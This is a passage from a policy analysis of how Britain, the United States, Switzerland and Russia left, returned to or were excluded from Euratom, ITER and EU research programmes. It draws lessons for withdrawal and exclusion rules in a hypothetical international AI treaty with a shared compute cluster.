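Euratom is legally separate from the EU but shares its members and institutions. Its inspectors checked that nobody diverted Britain's civil nuclear material to weapons. These checks are known as safeguards. Membership also gave Britain access to a common market in nuclear goods, nuclear agreements with supplier countries such as the United States, and research money, much of it for fusion.

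Britain left Euratom as part of leaving the EU, not because it disliked these arrangements. The government gave notice in March 2017, arguing that the two memberships were legally bound together. An AI treaty tied to a wider alliance could likewise lose a member over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Britain formally left Euratom on 31 January 2020 but remained under its rules until the end of that year. The government therefore had 45 months after giving notice to arrange replacements.

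When Britain left Euratom, the two sides first had to settle who owned the nuclear material. Under the Euratom Treaty, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programmes, but whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it. The Brexit withdrawal agreement transferred ownership of the material in Britain to the holders of those rights, with extra rules for material that users in the remaining EU countries had rights to use. Britain also took over the Euratom inspectors' equipment at British nuclear sites and agreed to pay the EU for it.

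The EU did not want to keep British plutonium, so there was no dispute over it. But the EU would have had great difficulty collecting it if it had wanted to. A joint AI body that legally owned chips inside each member's borders would have the same problem if a member left and refused to hand them over.

Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 and made Britain's own nuclear regulator responsible for safeguards inspections. Britain also signed new safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency and new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada. It amended its existing agreement with Japan, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Euratom at the end of December 2020.

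Britain managed all this in under four years, partly because it already had a nuclear industry and everyone it negotiated with wanted the trade to continue. A state leaving an AI treaty would probably find its suppliers less helpful. Under MIRI's draft, for example, members would refuse chip sales to outsiders by default.

### The fusion machine in Oxfordshire

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place. The UK Atomic Energy Authority owned and ran it at Culham, while Euratom paid most of the running costs. After Brexit, European scientists could have lost access to their best machine, and Britain could have lost most of its operating funds.

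In 2019 the European Commission extended the contract for the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine in Britain, to the end of 2020, and European teams kept running experiments there afterwards. JET shut down permanently in late 2023, according to *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*. Britain, as the host, had kept the machine, but by then it was forty years old and needed decommissioning.

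An AI cluster would lose its value much faster than JET did. This would only partly reduce the risk of a host keeping the cluster after leaving an AI treaty, because the host might need it only for a training run lasting a few months.

### Britain decides not to return

Britain took part in Euratom's research programme from 1973 until 2021, according to Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU's Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to 'almost double' fusion*. In December 2020, Britain and the EU drafted a protocol under which Britain would rejoin the programme by *association*, a status that lets a non-EU country take part on terms close to a member's. The draft also covered Fusion for Energy, the body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER. But the plan stalled, along with Britain's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

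In its *FIA Letter of support Euratom alternatives* (2023), the Fusion Industry Association complained that uncertainty over access had held up critical research funding for more than two and a half years. On 7 September 2023 the government announced that Britain would join Horizon Europe but stay out of Euratom's programme for good, according to ITER (2023). The reason, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, was that British industry's long absence from the Euratom and ITER programmes "cannot be reversed".

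This shows the risk of suspending a state's benefits as soon as it gives notice of leaving an AI treaty. A short suspension might change the government's mind, but a long one gives its researchers and companies time to find other partners, so the benefits are worth less to them by the time the members offer to restore them.

The decision also ended Britain's part in ITER, because Britain had belonged only through Euratom. Britain tried to keep working on the project, but EU officials refused to allow "cherry picking", the Financial Times reported in *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*. Rejoining Fusion for Energy would have cost Britain more than €150 million, before any discount, out of a budget of €1.4 billion for 2021 to 2025.

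Britain could instead have sought its own formal link with ITER. But every member, including Russia, would have had to approve it, as Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* pointed out.

The government put the money into a national programme called Fusion Futures. It planned to spend up to £650 million by 2027, on top of £126 million announced in 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In split from Euratom, U.K. will spend nearly $812 million*. The plans included a fusion fuel facility, a skills centre and more support for companies. At the exchange rate in the Financial Times report, £650 million was about five times the minimum cost of rejoining Fusion for Energy. But the two sums cover different periods and activities, and Britain would also have had to pay for Euratom's research programme.

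The Fusion Industry Association supported the national programme. Its members could expect some of the new money, and they cared more about building commercial reactors than about basic research. In Austria, the physicists who objected to leaving CERN had no comparable offer. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could likewise try to win over the users of a shared cluster by promising them a national one.

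No British programme of this size could replace ITER, and the industry acknowledged ITER's importance while supporting the decision. At an event in Oxfordshire to celebrate JET, the head of Euratom research, Elena Righi, appeared to invite Britain back. The government declined, saying that private investment would be a more efficient route to commercial reactors. In June 2025 it promised £2.5 billion for fusion over five years, part of it for work on a prototype power plant in Nottinghamshire.

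### The United States leaves ITER and returns

ITER lost a leading member before construction began. The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia had spent much of the 1990s designing the reactor together. By 1998 its expected cost had passed $8 billion, and the partners postponed construction while they looked for savings.

Members of Congress began to question whether the United States should stay in ITER. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson signed a one-year extension, but Congress cut the ITER budget from over $50 million in 1998 to $12.2 million in 1999, according to the American Institute of Physics. Part of the remaining money was for closing down the American work. The other three partners continued without the United States.

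President George W. Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would return to ITER. *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (Physics World, 2003) put the cost of the reactor at $5 billion by then. The other partners had therefore funded the project while its cost fell, and the United States came back in time to negotiate the terms of construction. It did lose some influence, however. For example, the final agreement used site requirements adopted in 2000, when the United States was outside the project.

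The United States lost little by leaving ITER because it hadn't yet committed to building anything, and its partners had good reason to welcome it back because it could share the cost. A leading AI state might expect similar treatment, but its return could be harder because four years outside an AI treaty could be long enough for it to overtake the members. The United States gained no such lead in fusion during its four years away from ITER.

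### The 2006 withdrawal terms

The agreement the partners signed in 2006 made leaving much more expensive. Its text appears in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The agreement entered into force on 24 October 2007, and no party could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, so the earliest possible notice was in October 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the year of notice, much as at CERN.

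Euratom, which hosts ITER, is the only party with no right to withdraw. It pays 45.6 per cent of the construction costs, and the reactor can't be moved to another country if the host loses interest. When the experiments end, ITER will hand over to France the facilities and a fund for decommissioning them.

A party that leaves ITER still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it also owes its agreed share of decommissioning. The United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion by the end of 2023, out of an expected total of $6.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). If it had left then, it could still have owed as much as $3.6 billion. Its main saving would have been its 13 per cent share of the later operating costs.

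These terms improve on an ordinary membership fee, which a leaver stops paying. But collecting what a leaver owes could be difficult, because the parties agreed to settle disputes by consultation and mediation, with arbitration only if both sides accept it. A member can also stay in and pay late. In December 2007, two months after the agreement entered into force, Congress cut the $160 million planned for ITER in 2008 by more than four-fifths. The United States remained a member, and its funding recovered the following year.

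The rules on intellectual property are much more favourable to a leaver. Members must grant each other permanent, royalty-free licences to the inventions they produce for ITER, for use in publicly funded fusion research. These licences survive withdrawal. A leaver has no comparable right to inventions made after it leaves, and it would lose its part in the experiments, which are the main reason for building ITER.

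These property rules make sense for fusion because the members want the technology to spread. Similar rules in an AI treaty could let a departing state keep using training methods, or even trained weights, it received as a member. Drafters who copied ITER's terms would have to decide which licences should end on withdrawal.

### Why the parts matter

ITER's members make nine-tenths of their contributions *in kind*, as finished components, systems or buildings, and the rest in cash. Each member pays its own companies and laboratories to make its parts, so the work also prepares them to build fusion reactors after ITER, and a member that left would keep this experience.

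Governments like the system because they can spend most of the money at home, but it is inefficient. Every member wanted to make some of the critical parts, according to Michel Claessens, quoted in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian account of an article in The Economist. Six members are making the magnets, for example, and all their parts have to fit together.

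If a member that paid only in cash were removed, the others could split its share of the cost, but replacing a member that supplies parts means finding another manufacturer, paying it and waiting while it learns to make them. Other members may already make something similar, but one late component can hold up everyone else's work. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says that no member's supplies are indispensable but that replacing them can cause delays. The project is already behind schedule. It originally hoped to start experiments in 2020, and in 2024 it postponed full operation to 2039.

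### Why Russia is still a partner

Russia remained a full member of ITER after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while CERN was preparing to end its cooperation with Russia. Russia contributes 9.1 per cent of ITER's construction costs. The parts it supplies include one of the large ring-shaped magnets that control the hot gas, ports for the reactor vessel, and the gyrotrons that produce microwaves to heat the gas. The EU's sanctions had long included an exception for ITER, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*.

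The most direct reason is that the ITER agreement has no way to expel a member. Ambrose (2022) reports in *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia* that the White House science office said so in June 2022, when it announced that the United States was winding down other research with Russia. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told the European Parliament the same thing in 2025.

The other members can't easily get around this. They could add an expulsion clause only if every party, including Russia, ratified it. They would also need Russia's agreement to end the treaty and start again. They can't leave together and build a new organisation around the reactor, because Euratom has no right to withdraw. General treaty law lets the other parties end a treaty with a state that has seriously broken it, but only unanimously, so China and India would have to agree. Jørgensen also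 told Parliament that Russia had met its obligations to ITER, according to Antena 3's *UE spune că e imposibil să excludă Rusia din proiectul ITER*.

CERN waited for its agreement to expire, but ITER's members would have to wait much longer. The ITER agreement runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting down the reactor unless France agrees to a shorter period. Shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, two years before full operation is scheduled to start. If the members want to run the main experiments for long, they need to extend the agreement. They must approve the extension unanimously by October 2036, so any member, including Russia, could block it.

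Keeping Russia in ITER also risks further delays and higher costs, the European Court of Auditors warned, according to Science|Business. Jørgensen said that the EU kept its bilateral fusion ties with Russia to a minimum and that operating ITER wouldn't depend on Russian intellectual property. If he is right, Russia's leverage as a supplier should shrink as it delivers its remaining parts, though its vote on the extension will still matter.

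FAIR, a particle accelerator centre under construction at Darmstadt, Germany, reduced Russia's role without expelling it as a shareholder. Independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding Russia, but FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and ordered replacements, mainly from European companies. This would be harder at ITER, because Russia owes it parts under the founding agreement and the EU's sanctions exempt the project.

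Relations between ITER and Russia have, if anything, grown closer in 2026. Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* reports that ITER signed an agreement on research and training with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June, and that the Russian science minister visited the site in July. In November Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company, said that the question of Russia leaving had never come up, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who had welcomed the return of his specialists from CERN as a gift, told a congress in St Petersburg on 2 December that Russia would take several management posts at ITER, according to RIA Novosti.

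### What this means for a shared AI cluster

Suppose several states build an AI cluster in the United States. American companies design the chips, South Korea supplies much of the memory, and other members mostly pay cash. The members that pay cash would be the easiest to cut off. Removing South Korea would interrupt the memory supply. South Korea's leverage would also last longer than Russia's at ITER, because the cluster would need new hardware every few years.

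The United States would have the advantages of both a host and a supplier. Members could copy ITER's rule that the host may not withdraw, but the United States would probably refuse to sign a treaty it could never leave. Even if it signed, the rule couldn't stop it from seizing the machines. Euratom is a safer host for ITER partly because a half-built reactor is of little use without the other members' parts, whereas a host could use a working AI cluster from the day it seized it.

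Putting the cluster in a smaller member state would help, because the United States would then lose access by leaving. Its allies might still hesitate to cut it off while they needed its chips. They could reduce that dependence by buying spare chips in advance, but these would soon become outdated.

Payments that continue after withdrawal would make leaving more expensive for any member that honoured them. Suppose a state promises 10 units a year for five years and leaves after two. Under ITER's terms it would still owe 30, but the other members might never collect it. They could ask for the 30 at the start and have a neutral bank hold it until each payment fell due. Losing that deposit could be a serious penalty for a small state. It would probably matter less to the United States, which spends far more on AI than any deposit its partners are likely to demand.

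## Switzerland's exclusion from EU research and exchange programmes

ITER's members can't exclude Russia, because the agreement has no provision for expelling a member. The EU can close its research programmes to a non-member much more easily, because the country needs new terms for each programme. The EU has used this against Switzerland twice, from 2014 in a dispute over immigration and from 2021 in a dispute over market rules. Both times, Switzerland lost research access because it had refused something else the EU wanted, not because it was trying to leave a research treaty.

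### What association gives a country

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €95 billion. It funds joint projects between institutions in several countries and gives grants to individual researchers and companies. EU members take part automatically, while associated countries sign an agreement and pay a yearly contribution. *Swiss Participation in the European Union's research and innovation programmes and initiatives* (2023), by the Swiss government's research secretariat (SERI), describes what a country without an agreement loses.

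| | Associated country | Non-associated country |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays its researchers | The EU | Usually their own government |
| Calls for proposals open to them | Almost all | About two-thirds |
| Leading a joint project | Yes | No |
| Grants to individuals | Yes | No |
| Say in designing the programme | Observer seats on committees | None |

The individual grants include those of the European Research Council (ERC), which are large and very competitive. In Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, 16.7 per cent of Swiss proposals for individual grants succeeded, the highest rate of any country.

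Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme for students and trainees, works in a similar way. A country outside it loses EU grants for exchanges, and its universities have to arrange places with foreign partners themselves.

When Switzerland is associated with EU research programmes, it wins back about as much money as it pays in. Across six sample years between 2004 and 2019, the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) reports that Switzerland paid the EU a total of CHF 2,183 million and Swiss institutions won CHF 2,130 million. Exclusion therefore saves the Swiss government roughly what Swiss scientists lose, and the government can spend the savings on replacement grants. The threat of exclusion is effective mostly to the extent that Switzerland values what money can't replace, such as contacts and prestige.

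### The first exclusion

In February 2014, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters backed an initiative "against mass immigration", which called for annual limits that would have conflicted with Switzerland's agreement with the EU on the free movement of people. The Swiss government then declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia, which had joined the EU the year before. The EU suspended talks on Switzerland's association to Horizon 2020 and Erasmus+.

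For months, researchers in Switzerland didn't know what they could apply for. They missed two rounds of ERC grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation ran replacement competitions. In December 2014, Switzerland and the EU signed a partial association agreement, backdated to September. It reopened the ERC and some other parts of the programme to researchers in Switzerland, while the Swiss government paid for their work in most of the rest.

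The partial deal lasted until the end of 2016, and full association after that depended on Switzerland ratifying the Croatia protocol. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a mild immigration law that gave local jobseekers some priority but set no quotas. Switzerland ratified the protocol the same month and became fully associated on 1 January 2017. It didn't return to Erasmus+ and has since paid for exchanges through its own scheme.

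Switzerland risked losing market access as well as research access. Its free movement agreement is one of seven that it signed with the EU in 1999, known as Bilaterals I. The others cover research, public procurement, farm trade, product approvals, and land and air transport. Under a *guillotine clause*, if either side terminates one agreement, all seven cease to apply six months later. Switzerland therefore cannot drop free movement and keep the market access that the other agreements provide.

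The guillotine clause is a forfeiture clause with a very large penalty, and neither side has ever triggered it. Using it would hurt the EU's own exporters and its citizens who work in Switzerland. But the EU could withhold research access without triggering the clause, by not renewing the research agreement. That agreement is the only one of the seven that needs renewing for each programme, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, *Research*, 2025).

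### The second exclusion

The EU also wanted a general treaty on how Switzerland would adopt changes in EU market law and how the two sides would settle disputes. The Swiss government rejected the draft on 26 May 2021, citing "substantial differences", according to Swissinfo's *Why is Horizon Europe important for Switzerland and the European Union?*. On 12 June the EU told SERI that it would treat Switzerland as a non-associated country in Horizon Europe. Until then, Swiss researchers could apply as if an agreement were coming. Switzerland also lost its place in Euratom's research programme and in ITER.

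SERI complained that the EU had linked association to "political developments in unrelated areas", while the EU, according to the FDFA, viewed association in light of its relations with Switzerland as a whole. On this view, Switzerland couldn't expect to choose the parts of the relationship it liked and leave the rest unsettled.

Both accounts seem accurate. A physics grant has nothing to do with how a tribunal settles a dispute over product standards. But this separation also made research convenient leverage, because the EU could withhold it without disrupting trade.

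Switzerland's parliament had already approved more than CHF 6 billion for the 2021–27 programmes, according to Swissinfo's *EU confirms Swiss ‘third country’ status for research projects*. The government used some of this to pay Swiss participants directly in the calls that stayed open. For the closed calls, it funded alternatives through the Swiss National Science Foundation, the innovation agency Innosuisse and the European Space Agency, according to Fill and Bamert's *Swiss participation in Horizon Europe*.

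The EU restored access in stages during negotiations on a new package of treaties, which ran from March to December 2024. In July it admitted Swiss researchers to the ERC's next three competitions. When the talks ended in December, it opened almost all of Horizon Europe to them from the start of 2025. The two sides signed a programmes agreement on 10 November 2025, which made Switzerland an associated country retroactively from 1 January 2025, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025).

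### What Switzerland lost

The best figures come from SERI's *The Impact of Switzerland's Participation in the EU Framework Programmes* (2026). Where necessary, the table shows the report's Horizon 2020 totals as yearly averages.

| Swiss yearly average | Horizon 2020, 2014–20 | Horizon Europe, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| All participations | 710 | 610 |
| Participations in joint projects | About 547 | 610 |
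| Individual grants | About 163 | Closed to Switzerland |
| Joint projects led | About 40 | Closed to Switzerland |
| Funding for participants | CHF 435 million | CHF 431 million |

Total participation fell by 14 per cent, but participation in joint projects rose by about 12 per cent. Horizon Europe's budget is about 16 per cent larger than its predecessor's, so the Swiss share of joint projects probably changed little. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for 2021–24 were still incomplete in January 2026, and the earlier average includes the years of the first exclusion, which lowers the baseline.

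Switzerland's replacement measures cost about as much as membership. They came to CHF 2,651 million for 2021–24, or about CHF 663 million a year, according to SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025). Of the total, CHF 1,822 million was for participants in open calls and CHF 829 million was for alternatives to closed ones. Switzerland's contribution to the EU for 2025, its first year back, was CHF 666 million, according to economiesuisse's *Parliament secures participation in EU research programs* (2025).

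But the replacement money took time to arrive. Swissinfo's *Swiss research funding drops due to Horizon Europe freeze* reports that federal spending on research and development was 16 per cent lower in 2021 than in 2019, mainly because payments to the EU had stopped. In June 2025 the government added CHF 75 million for the 2021–24 calls because it expected applications to exceed the funds available.

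Swiss grants could not give Swiss institutions the lead role in EU projects. If Swiss institutions had kept leading about 40 joint projects a year, they would have led roughly 160 between 2021 and 2024. The lead institution assembles the partners and has the most influence over the plan, so losing this role also weakens the contacts that bring in later projects.

SERI interviewed six organisations that had taken part in many Horizon 2020 projects. They described the exclusion as manageable thanks to the national money, but some felt they had lost visibility and influence among European partners, and they agreed that a longer exclusion would be a serious risk. According to EuroTech Universities' *Monitoring the non-association of Switzerland to Horizon Europe* (2023), EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, noticed after two years that its researchers were receiving fewer invitations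 to join European projects and that the first start-ups were relocating. EPFL was also one of SERI's six interviewees, so the two sources aren't entirely independent. Organisations that win a lot of EU money also have an obvious reason to emphasise the damage.

The first exclusion did more visible harm to participation, even though it was shorter and only partial. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *European research excellence in times of non-association* reports a "sharp decline" in EU funding for Swiss institutions between 2014 and 2017. SERI attributes the drop at the start of Horizon 2020 partly to uncertainty, because researchers across Europe didn't know whether a Swiss partner could take part. When Switzerland was excluded again in 2021, the rules were clearer and it already knew how to fund its own participants. A country that has been through one exclusion may therefore fear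 the next one less.

It's also hard to show how much recipients gain from EU grants. SERI's 2026 study compares companies whose proposals scored just above the funding threshold with those just below it, since these should be similar in other ways. Employment was higher among the winners, but there were too few companies for the difference to be statistically significant. The study found no effect on total turnover. It measures the value of winning a grant compared with being rejected, and provides little evidence about the value of working with foreign partners for years.

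Access to sensitive research was harder for Switzerland to replace. The EU restricts some calls in fields such as quantum technology and space, and associated countries don't automatically qualify. Philipp Treutlein, a quantum physicist at the University of Basel, warned in SERI's study that Switzerland could be permanently sidelined in his field. In April 2025 the European Commission gave Switzerland full access to that year's Horizon Europe calls in strategic areas, including AI and quantum technology. Calls on cybersecurity and semiconductors in a related programme, Digital Europe, remained closed to Swiss applicants. An AI treaty might also restrict its most sensitive projects to a few trusted members, but the other members would then have less to lose by leaving.

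### Did losing research access change Swiss policy?

The case that research access influenced Switzerland is strongest for 2016. Its partial association with the EU research programme was about to expire, and full association required it to ratify the Croatia protocol. Switzerland did so about two weeks before the deadline, and that deadline probably explains much of the timing of the ratification.

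Exclusion from the research and exchange programmes is less likely to explain why parliament gave up on immigration quotas. Quotas would have broken the free movement agreement and, through the guillotine clause, put the other agreements at risk. This gave Swiss politicians a strong reason to avoid quotas even if they didn't care about research.

The Swiss government rejected the treaty in 2021, mainly over wage protection, state aid and the rights of EU citizens in Switzerland. It did so even though it had been through the first exclusion and there were fears that a breakdown would affect Swiss access to Horizon Europe too. The EU had also made clear that it wouldn't keep updating the market agreements without a settlement, so the two threats together failed to secure Swiss agreement.

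Switzerland later agreed to a package that resembles the one it had refused. The new treaties will set rules for how Switzerland adopts changes in EU law in the areas they cover. If a dispute goes to arbitration and depends on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal must refer that question to the EU's Court of Justice. Switzerland also won some concessions, so the agreement doesn't show that it simply gave in.

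Market access was probably the larger reason for the return. The EU buys about half of Switzerland's goods exports. A study for the Swiss economic ministry estimated that GDP in 2045 would be 4.90 per cent lower if Switzerland lost both the Bilaterals I and its research association, according to SECO's *Economic impact of discontinuation of first package of bilateral agreements*.

Research probably accounts for only a small part of that figure. A study published by the industry association scienceindustries (2025) reports a simulation in which EU research programmes raise the EU's GDP by up to 0.17 per cent. The two studies cover different economies, so the comparison is rough. But even if Switzerland's gain were five times as large, it would be 0.85 per cent of GDP, or about a sixth of the estimated loss.

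The domestic argument was also largely about issues other than research and exchange programmes. In 2025 the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, told delegates of his Radical-Liberal Party that Switzerland would gradually lose its privileged access to the EU market without the new agreements. Opponents warned about bureaucracy and weaker democratic rights. The delegates backed the package by 330 votes to 104, according to Swissinfo's *Radical-Liberals back Switzerland-EU accords*.

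Research has broad support in Swiss politics. When parliament granted another CHF 58.3 million for EU research programmes in 2026, only the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects*. Lawmakers argued that Switzerland must not be shut out again. The Senate was more divided over the treaty package, voting 29 to 15 to take it up. Eight of the opponents came from the Centre and Radical-Liberal parties, as Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* reports. Paying for research access is easier to support than accepting immigration rules and foreign judges to keep it.

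The exclusion seems to have given scientists and universities a strong reason to push for a settlement, and it may have hastened one. I doubt it would have changed Swiss policy without the threat to trade, because Switzerland could replace most of the money for about the same amount as its old fee. The Swiss case suggests that members would be less likely to leave an AI treaty if they would also lose trade by leaving.

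### If Swiss voters reject the package

The European Parliament approved the new package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, as reported in OTS's *Lopatka* (2026). EU governments still have to conclude the agreements, and both chambers of the Swiss parliament have to agree on the details before the public votes.

Switzerland has not decided what kind of vote to hold. The government proposed an optional referendum, which opponents could trigger by collecting signatures. A simple majority of voters would decide it. One committee of the lower house instead wants a mandatory referendum that also requires a majority of the cantons, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026). That would be harder for supporters to win, because a small rural canton counts for as much as Zurich.

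Swiss researchers already have access to EU programmes because the programmes agreement, which is part of the package, applies provisionally. If voters reject the package, they put that access at risk. scienceindustries warns that long-term association depends largely on ratification, and an official FDFA slide presentation lists the loss of Horizon Europe and Erasmus+ among the consequences of "doing nothing". Horizon Europe ends in 2027 in any case, so the larger loss would probably be a place in its successor. The EU could exclude Switzerland again by not agreeing terms.

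Restoring access before the vote may help the EU, because Swiss universities can now warn voters about losing grants they already hold. But Switzerland could also receive several years of benefits and then vote no. An AI treaty that gave a hesitant state computing time while its parliament debated ratification would carry the same risk.

Erasmus+ shows how little a country can want a benefit after years without it. Switzerland could rejoin in 2027, thirteen years after the talks stopped. The Senate approved the CHF 193 million needed for that year by only 23 votes to 19, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate approves Erasmus+ funding amid debate on EU deals*. Some senators thought it too expensive when public finances were tight. The research minister, Guy Parmelin, argued that the benefits far outweighed the cost and that the EU might react badly to a refusal.

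### Britain, Hungary and Israel

Britain had a similar experience after leaving the EU, which held up its association to Horizon Europe during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. Meanwhile, the British government funded successful applicants itself. The two sides settled the dispute in February 2023, and Britain became associated on 1 January 2024. As in Switzerland, research access returned only after progress on the main dispute, and there were much bigger reasons than research to settle it.

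Hungary is an EU member, so the EU couldn't exclude it by leaving an association agreement unsigned. In December 2022 EU governments instead barred new grants to Hungary's "public interest trusts" and the institutions they ran, which included about twenty universities. They were concerned about conflicts of interest because politicians sat on the trusts' boards. The decision covered Horizon Europe and Erasmus+, but universities outside the trusts could still apply. Hungary's government responded much as Switzerland's had, by creating national programmes for research and student exchanges.

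Hungary couldn't veto the research ban alone because the decision needed only a qualified majority, which generally means at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU was also withholding much larger sums from Hungary at the time, so the ban was a small part of the pressure.

The same voting rule protected Israel, which has been associated with EU research programmes since 1996. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a partial suspension over the humanitarian situation in Gaza. The suspension would have barred Israeli companies, including those working on drones and AI, from a fund for start-ups, but left university researchers' access unchanged. Germany and Italy didn't support it. Together they have nearly a third of the EU's population, so they needed only a few other members to block the proposal, and it had not passed by the end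 of 2025.

| Case | What exclusion required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2014 and 2021 | Leaving an agreement unsigned | Excluded |
| Britain, 2021 | Leaving an agreement unfinished | Excluded |
| Hungary's university trusts, 2022 | A qualified majority | Barred from new grants |
| Israel, 2025 | A qualified majority | No suspension by the end of 2025 |

The EU found it easiest to exclude a country when it only had to leave an agreement unsigned. Switzerland's friends in the EU would have needed to get an agreement concluded to help it, whereas Israel's friends could prevent its exclusion by withholding their votes. As with CERN's vote on Dubna, the result depended on which side needed the votes. This is another reason to let access under an AI treaty expire by default, since the United States has more allies than Israel and more to offer them, and could probably block a vote to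 exclude it more easily.

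## Measured effects of cutting Russian science off after 2022

Switzerland lost EU research grants but kept its access to journals, laboratory suppliers and most of its foreign partners. Russia lost much of its access to all of these within months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Databases of scientific papers show that Russian publishing then fell sharply. The share of the fall caused by exclusion is much harder to determine.

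### What Russia lost

In March 2022 the European Commission stopped signing research contracts with Russian organisations and froze their payments under existing grants. In April the EU removed Russian state bodies from its research programmes. Eighty-six joint projects had been under way at the start of 2022, according to *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026). Orlova runs T-invariant, a media project for Russian academics at home and abroad.

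In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned two leading technical universities, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Skoltech, which made it illegal for Americans to work with them. By April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organisations were on at least one Western sanctions list. Suppliers cannot sell scientific equipment or software to these organisations.

Many universities and laboratories also chose to cut ties. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, which received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022. DESY, a German particle physics laboratory, barred its scientists from publishing or attending conferences with colleagues from sanctioned institutions, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), a paper by opponents of such measures. The International Mathematical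 Union cancelled its planned congress in St Petersburg. A month after the invasion, *Cutting Ties* (Dezhina, 2022) noted that some countries still wanted scientists to keep up their personal contacts.

About 15 academic publishers stopped selling to research organisations in Russia and Belarus. Two companies closed the main databases of scientific papers, Web of Science and Scopus, to Russian institutions. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5 per cent of the world's subscription-based research. That estimate excludes papers that anyone can read for free. Chinese partners have since given Russian researchers access to international databases, and most journals kept accepting papers by Russian authors.

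The Russian government also restricted contact. Since June 2025, foreigners have needed the approval of the FSB, Russia's security service, to take part in certain kinds of research. By May 2026 the government had banned at least 18 Western universities, alliances and academic programmes as "undesirable". Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. So a Russian physicist who stops writing papers with a German colleague may be following German rules or Russian ones, or may be afraid.

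### How far publishing fell

Russia's share of papers in Scopus doubled in the decade before the war, from 1.9 to 3.9 per cent. It then fell to 3 per cent in 2022, according to figures from Moscow's Higher School of Economics reported by Re: Russia (2024).

A fall of almost a quarter in one year seems too fast to be mainly due to damaged research, because many papers published in 2022 described work done before the invasion. Part of the fall probably came from conference papers, which dropped from 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022 and 10,600 in roughly the first ten months of 2023. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* lists travel restrictions, cancelled projects, emigration and trouble getting equipment among the causes. But a Russian university funding programme launched in 2021 had begun to count only journal articles, so scientists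 had less reason to attend conferences anyway.

Researchers who studied Russian journal articles in Web of Science up to 2023 found that total output also fell sharply, while the share written with foreign co-authors stayed fairly stable. In a summary for LSE (2024), they attributed the decline to both sanctions and causes inside Russia, such as repression. In their full study, they gave more weight to the internal causes, partly because foreign scientists didn't seem to be turning away from Russian colleagues.

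A stable share of papers with foreign co-authors is weak evidence for this. Suppose Russia publishes 100 papers, 30 of them with foreign co-authors, and a shortage of imported equipment then stops a fifth of all projects. Russia now publishes 80 papers, 24 of them with foreign co-authors. The share is still 30 per cent, although exclusion caused the whole loss.

The study also found a clear exception in particle physics, where joint work with each of Germany, the United States, China and India fell sharply. Particle physicists depend on huge machines that governments fund together, so they suffer when governments end agreements. In soil science, astronomy and pure mathematics, collaboration with the main foreign partners mostly followed its earlier trends.

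Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, found a similar pattern among scientists who stayed in Russia. They published less on nuclear physics, plasma physics and some materials science, and more on food security and the economy. Ding attributes the losses to shortages of equipment, chemicals and software, but didn't measure the shortages. The topic trends also cover several years before the invasion, so it is unclear how much of the change came after it.

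Orlova argues that sanctions haven't weakened Russia's natural sciences or technology, and that the social sciences and humanities suffered most. By 2023–24, leading universities had closed or suspended more than 90 per cent of their dual-degree programmes with Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations. But Orlova's evidence on the natural sciences is largely state support and new agreements with foreign partners, which don't measure how much research gets done. The fall in particle physics suggests that the claim about the natural sciences is too strong.

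### A closer look at economists

The most careful estimate covers only economics. Sánchez Bachiller (2025), in *The academic cost of international conflict*, compared papers by authors based in Russia with other papers in the same issue of the same journal. All were published before 2022, so the war couldn't have affected the research itself. From 2022 the Russian papers received about 6 per cent fewer citations than expected. The gap grew to about 13 per cent in 2023 but had largely closed by 2024.

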